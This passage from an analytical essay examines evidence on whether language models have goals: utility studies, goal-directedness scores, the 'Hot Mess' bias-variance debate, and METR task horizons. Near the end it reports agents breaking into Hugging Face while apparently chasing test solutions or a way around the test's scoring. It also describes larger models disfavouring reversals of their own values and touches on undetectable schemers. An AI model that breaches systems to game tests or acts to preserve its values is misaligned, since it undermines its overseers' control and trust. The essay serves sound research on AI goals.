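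Both sets of answers are coherent, since a flat ranking also contains no cycles. But the two formats produce different utility functions from the same network, so low rates of cycling within one format can't show that a model has the same preferences across formats.

It is less clear which format better predicts how GPT-4o would act. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model may deny favouring any country when asked directly, and they would presumably treat "No preference" as another such denial. Khan and colleagues would answer that the forced choice creates a preference, much as a shopper will pick one of two identical tins if told to. But a shopper with no real preference should switch when offered ten of the other tin for the price of one, and the exchange rates imply that GPT-4o often wouldn't. A better test would keep the middle option and vary the numbers. If the model still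 answered "No preference" between one life and ten, it would be declining to compare lives rather than valuing them equally.

The objection also applies more to some outcomes than to others. GPT-4o would probably not choose the middle of a scale between a pet parrot and an asteroid impact, so the general finding about rankings may hold even if the exchange rates don't.

Khan and colleagues found similar shifts when they gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the possible answers or whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the human answers from different countries. They also had models rate job applicants' cover letters written to express contrasting cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted some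 ratings considerably.

Mazeika and colleagues had tested GPT-4o and a smaller version of it with seven languages, deliberate typing errors, different labels for the options and several phrasings of the question. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations. They also placed the questions after unrelated software code, and the utilities of seven sampled outcomes hardly changed as the code got longer. None of these tests allowed the model to decline to choose, so the results don't conflict with Khan's. Together, the studies suggest that rewording a forced choice has little effect on a model's ranking of outcomes, while allowing the model to decline has a much larger effect.

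Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rate futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to rate these futures lower the more severe the reversal, which bears on whether their targets last. The researchers added that this did not show present models actively resisting changes to their values. Answering a questionnaire in favour of keeping its values does not show that a model would act to keep them.

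### Abilities put to use

A different way to study targets is to give a model one and see how fully it uses its abilities to reach it. A weak chess player who thinks hard about every move is more goal-directed in this sense than a grandmaster who plays while watching television, even if the grandmaster wins. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a score:

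goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀).

*R* is the model's average result on a task, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. The estimate of *R*\* came from testing the model on each part of the task separately and then simulating the whole task. The maximum-entropy measure applied to the mouse in the maze did not correct for ability, so a clumsy mouse scored badly even if it strongly wanted the cheese.

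In the simplest task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could with two blocks from a set of three to five, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. Suppose random pairs average 15 centimetres, the model's towers average 17, and they could have averaged 18 given its skill at measuring. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or 0.67. A model that measures badly even when measuring is its only task can still score 1, because its towers are compared with what its own measuring skill allows.

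One measurement of an 8-centimetre block is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, while the average of 16 is off by only 0.2. Yet all eight models took fewer measurements per block when estimating was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

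In the other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build the towers despite random interference and irrelevant Wikipedia passages, and do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and most models fell clearly short on some tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

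The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Still, every task involved stacking blocks. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in the spring of 2025 and had to leave out models trained to reason at length, because these kept inventing the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the models people use now.

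They also tested only goals stated in the prompt, and noted that a model may have acquired others in training. A low score is therefore evidence that the model isn't fully pursuing the stated goal, but not that it has no goal. If developers rewarded short answers, for instance, stopping after one measurement is a good way to produce one. Gemini may then have been pursuing tall towers weakly or brevity strongly. We could separate the two by making the model write the same amount whatever it did, and checking whether it used the extra lines to measure.

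*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes of the model's internal activity, like those that found planned routes in the Sokoban network. The agent coped with changes to its surroundings that didn't make the task harder or easier, and with tasks that required reaching an intermediate goal first. But its behaviour was also affected by things that looked like goals and were irrelevant to the task. An agent that reaches the right place in a hundred environments without such decoys may therefore be responding partly to what goals usually look like.

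### The same mistake or a different one

We can also learn about a model's target from its mistakes. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time may be aiming at something other than what we intended, but if its wrong answers vary, no single aim explains them all.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

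*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is its *error-incoherence*. Here is how it works when the correct answer is 10:

| Answers on four attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
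| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 9.9, 10.1, 9.9, 10.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 100% |

The researcher has to supply the correct answer. If we decided the answer was 12, the model in the first row would make no errors, and the figure in the second row would rise to 100%. The scatter wouldn't change, but what we call bias depends on the target we have in mind.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. They generally ran each model at least 30 times per question and adapted the split to the type of answer. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked the same question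 about being disconnected.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves downhill towards the lowest point of a function. As network size increased, the networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers took this to suggest that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

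They concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They made an exception for goals that developers train in by mistake, because a more capable model may pursue a wrong training objective more consistently, and the bias from that objective would then come to dominate.

### What the critics said about the mess

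RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that makes almost no errors can still have an error-incoherence of nearly 100%, as in the last row of the table, and nobody should find it comforting that a very powerful machine's tiny errors are random. A broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by this measure.

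Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, accepted the point about the broken model and apologized for parts of a blog post accompanying the paper. But he thought a model whose errors were nearly all variance would be much better to face, because any unwanted goal it pursued would change from one copy or moment to the next.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when both total error and variance fall. Suppose an old model has an error of 50, of which 25 is variance, and a new one has an error of 10, of which 8 is variance. Error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 80%, but variance has fallen by more than two-thirds. A reader who hears that AI is becoming more of a mess would probably not expect variance to have fallen.

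The two also disagreed about how coherence changes with model size. RobertM thought most of the experiments showed coherence staying the same or improving in larger models. Sohl-Dickstein replied that incoherence increased robustly with intelligence in two of the three main settings. One was the imitation of the downhill program, and the other was a survey in which people ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by how intelligent and how coherent they seemed. Neither tests a language model on the sort of work people give it, so I don't think they count for much against the mixed results from Qwen3.

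The finding about length is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors in the long attempts were less consistent, though accuracy was nearly the same. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggested that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the wrong answers look plausible than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argued that the single figure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes.

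Hägele and colleagues wrote that before reinforcement learning, language models "are dynamical systems, but not optimizers". A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule. They argued that optimizers of a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small share of such systems, so we shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort.

RobertM quoted a reply from Claude Opus 4.5 that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, and that training is not a random search. Sohl-Dickstein agreed with the first observation and said it was his point, since every useful property takes work to train in. That is a fair reply, but it leaves very little of the argument. AI companies are working hard to train models that can finish long and difficult tasks, and the rarity of optimizers doesn't show how likely they are to succeed. The argument about the number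 of possible schemers had the same weakness. The contrast between dynamical systems and optimizing systems is also misleading, because Flint's ball in a valley is both.

Sohl-Dickstein said he expects smarter models to act more like optimizers of the outcomes that developers train them to achieve. He and RobertM disagree about how such a model will behave when it fails. Sohl-Dickstein classed a deceptive schemer as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But the experiments divide a model's error into bias and variance, so they couldn't detect a schemer that made no errors on the test questions.

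### One long task and many contexts

In the comments under RobertM's post, one of the researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word. The study measured whether errors are consistent across separate samples, not whether errors within a single run are consistent with one another.

An agent could manage a warehouse in ten separate month-long trials and go wrong in all of them, each time working steadily towards a different end, such as emptying the shelves in the first trial and filling the aisles in the second. Across the trials, we would say that it had no stable target. Yet anyone who worked in the warehouse during the first trial could have predicted thousands of the agent's decisions from one short description. Yudkowsky's condition that a target must persist for longer than we observe the system is therefore met within each trial but not across all ten.

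The best evidence on persistence *within* a task is the length of the tasks that agents can finish. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. METR's *June 2026 progress report* adds that agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks.

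An agent that lost track of its target every few minutes could hardly do this. Soares's argument that long tasks require getting around obstacles therefore applies to existing systems, at least in the weak sense of "goal-directed". The argument is also compatible with the results on error-incoherence, because a model can finish more long tasks than its predecessor while a larger share of its remaining errors is random.

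But these tasks come with instructions that the agent can usually consult as it works, so the persistence may be a property of the agent and its instructions together. We can't tell from a time of 16 hours what the same network would pursue under different instructions, or whether anything would carry over from one job to the next.

To show that a target holds across contexts, someone would have to find an outcome that a model keeps favouring when nobody has asked for it. Suppose a model recommended one company's products in travel plans, recipes and code. If it found less obvious ways to do so after users banned the company's name, that would be good evidence of a target in the strong sense. The preferences reported in *Utility Engineering* could be a starting point for such a test, since some of them reappear in different languages and after pages of unrelated code. We still lack evidence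 that a model will change its methods to satisfy them.

Investigators already have to attribute goals to agents outside such experiments. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the first account, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents were after the solutions to a test. The August investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which Greenblatt (2026) summarizes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, pointed mainly to an attempt to understand and get around the test's scoring. Either goal could explain the break-in, but agents that already had the solutions would have had a reason to go ahead only if they had the second goal.

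METR had by then urged AI companies to record such incidents and to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, including how training and deployment produced those motives. According to The Decoder, METR would ideally like independent researchers to do this. METR's June report had rated incidents by two simpler standards: how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and what it did to avoid detection. An investigator can apply both standards without deciding what the agent was ultimately after, but judging that it acted knowingly already means taking the intentional stance.
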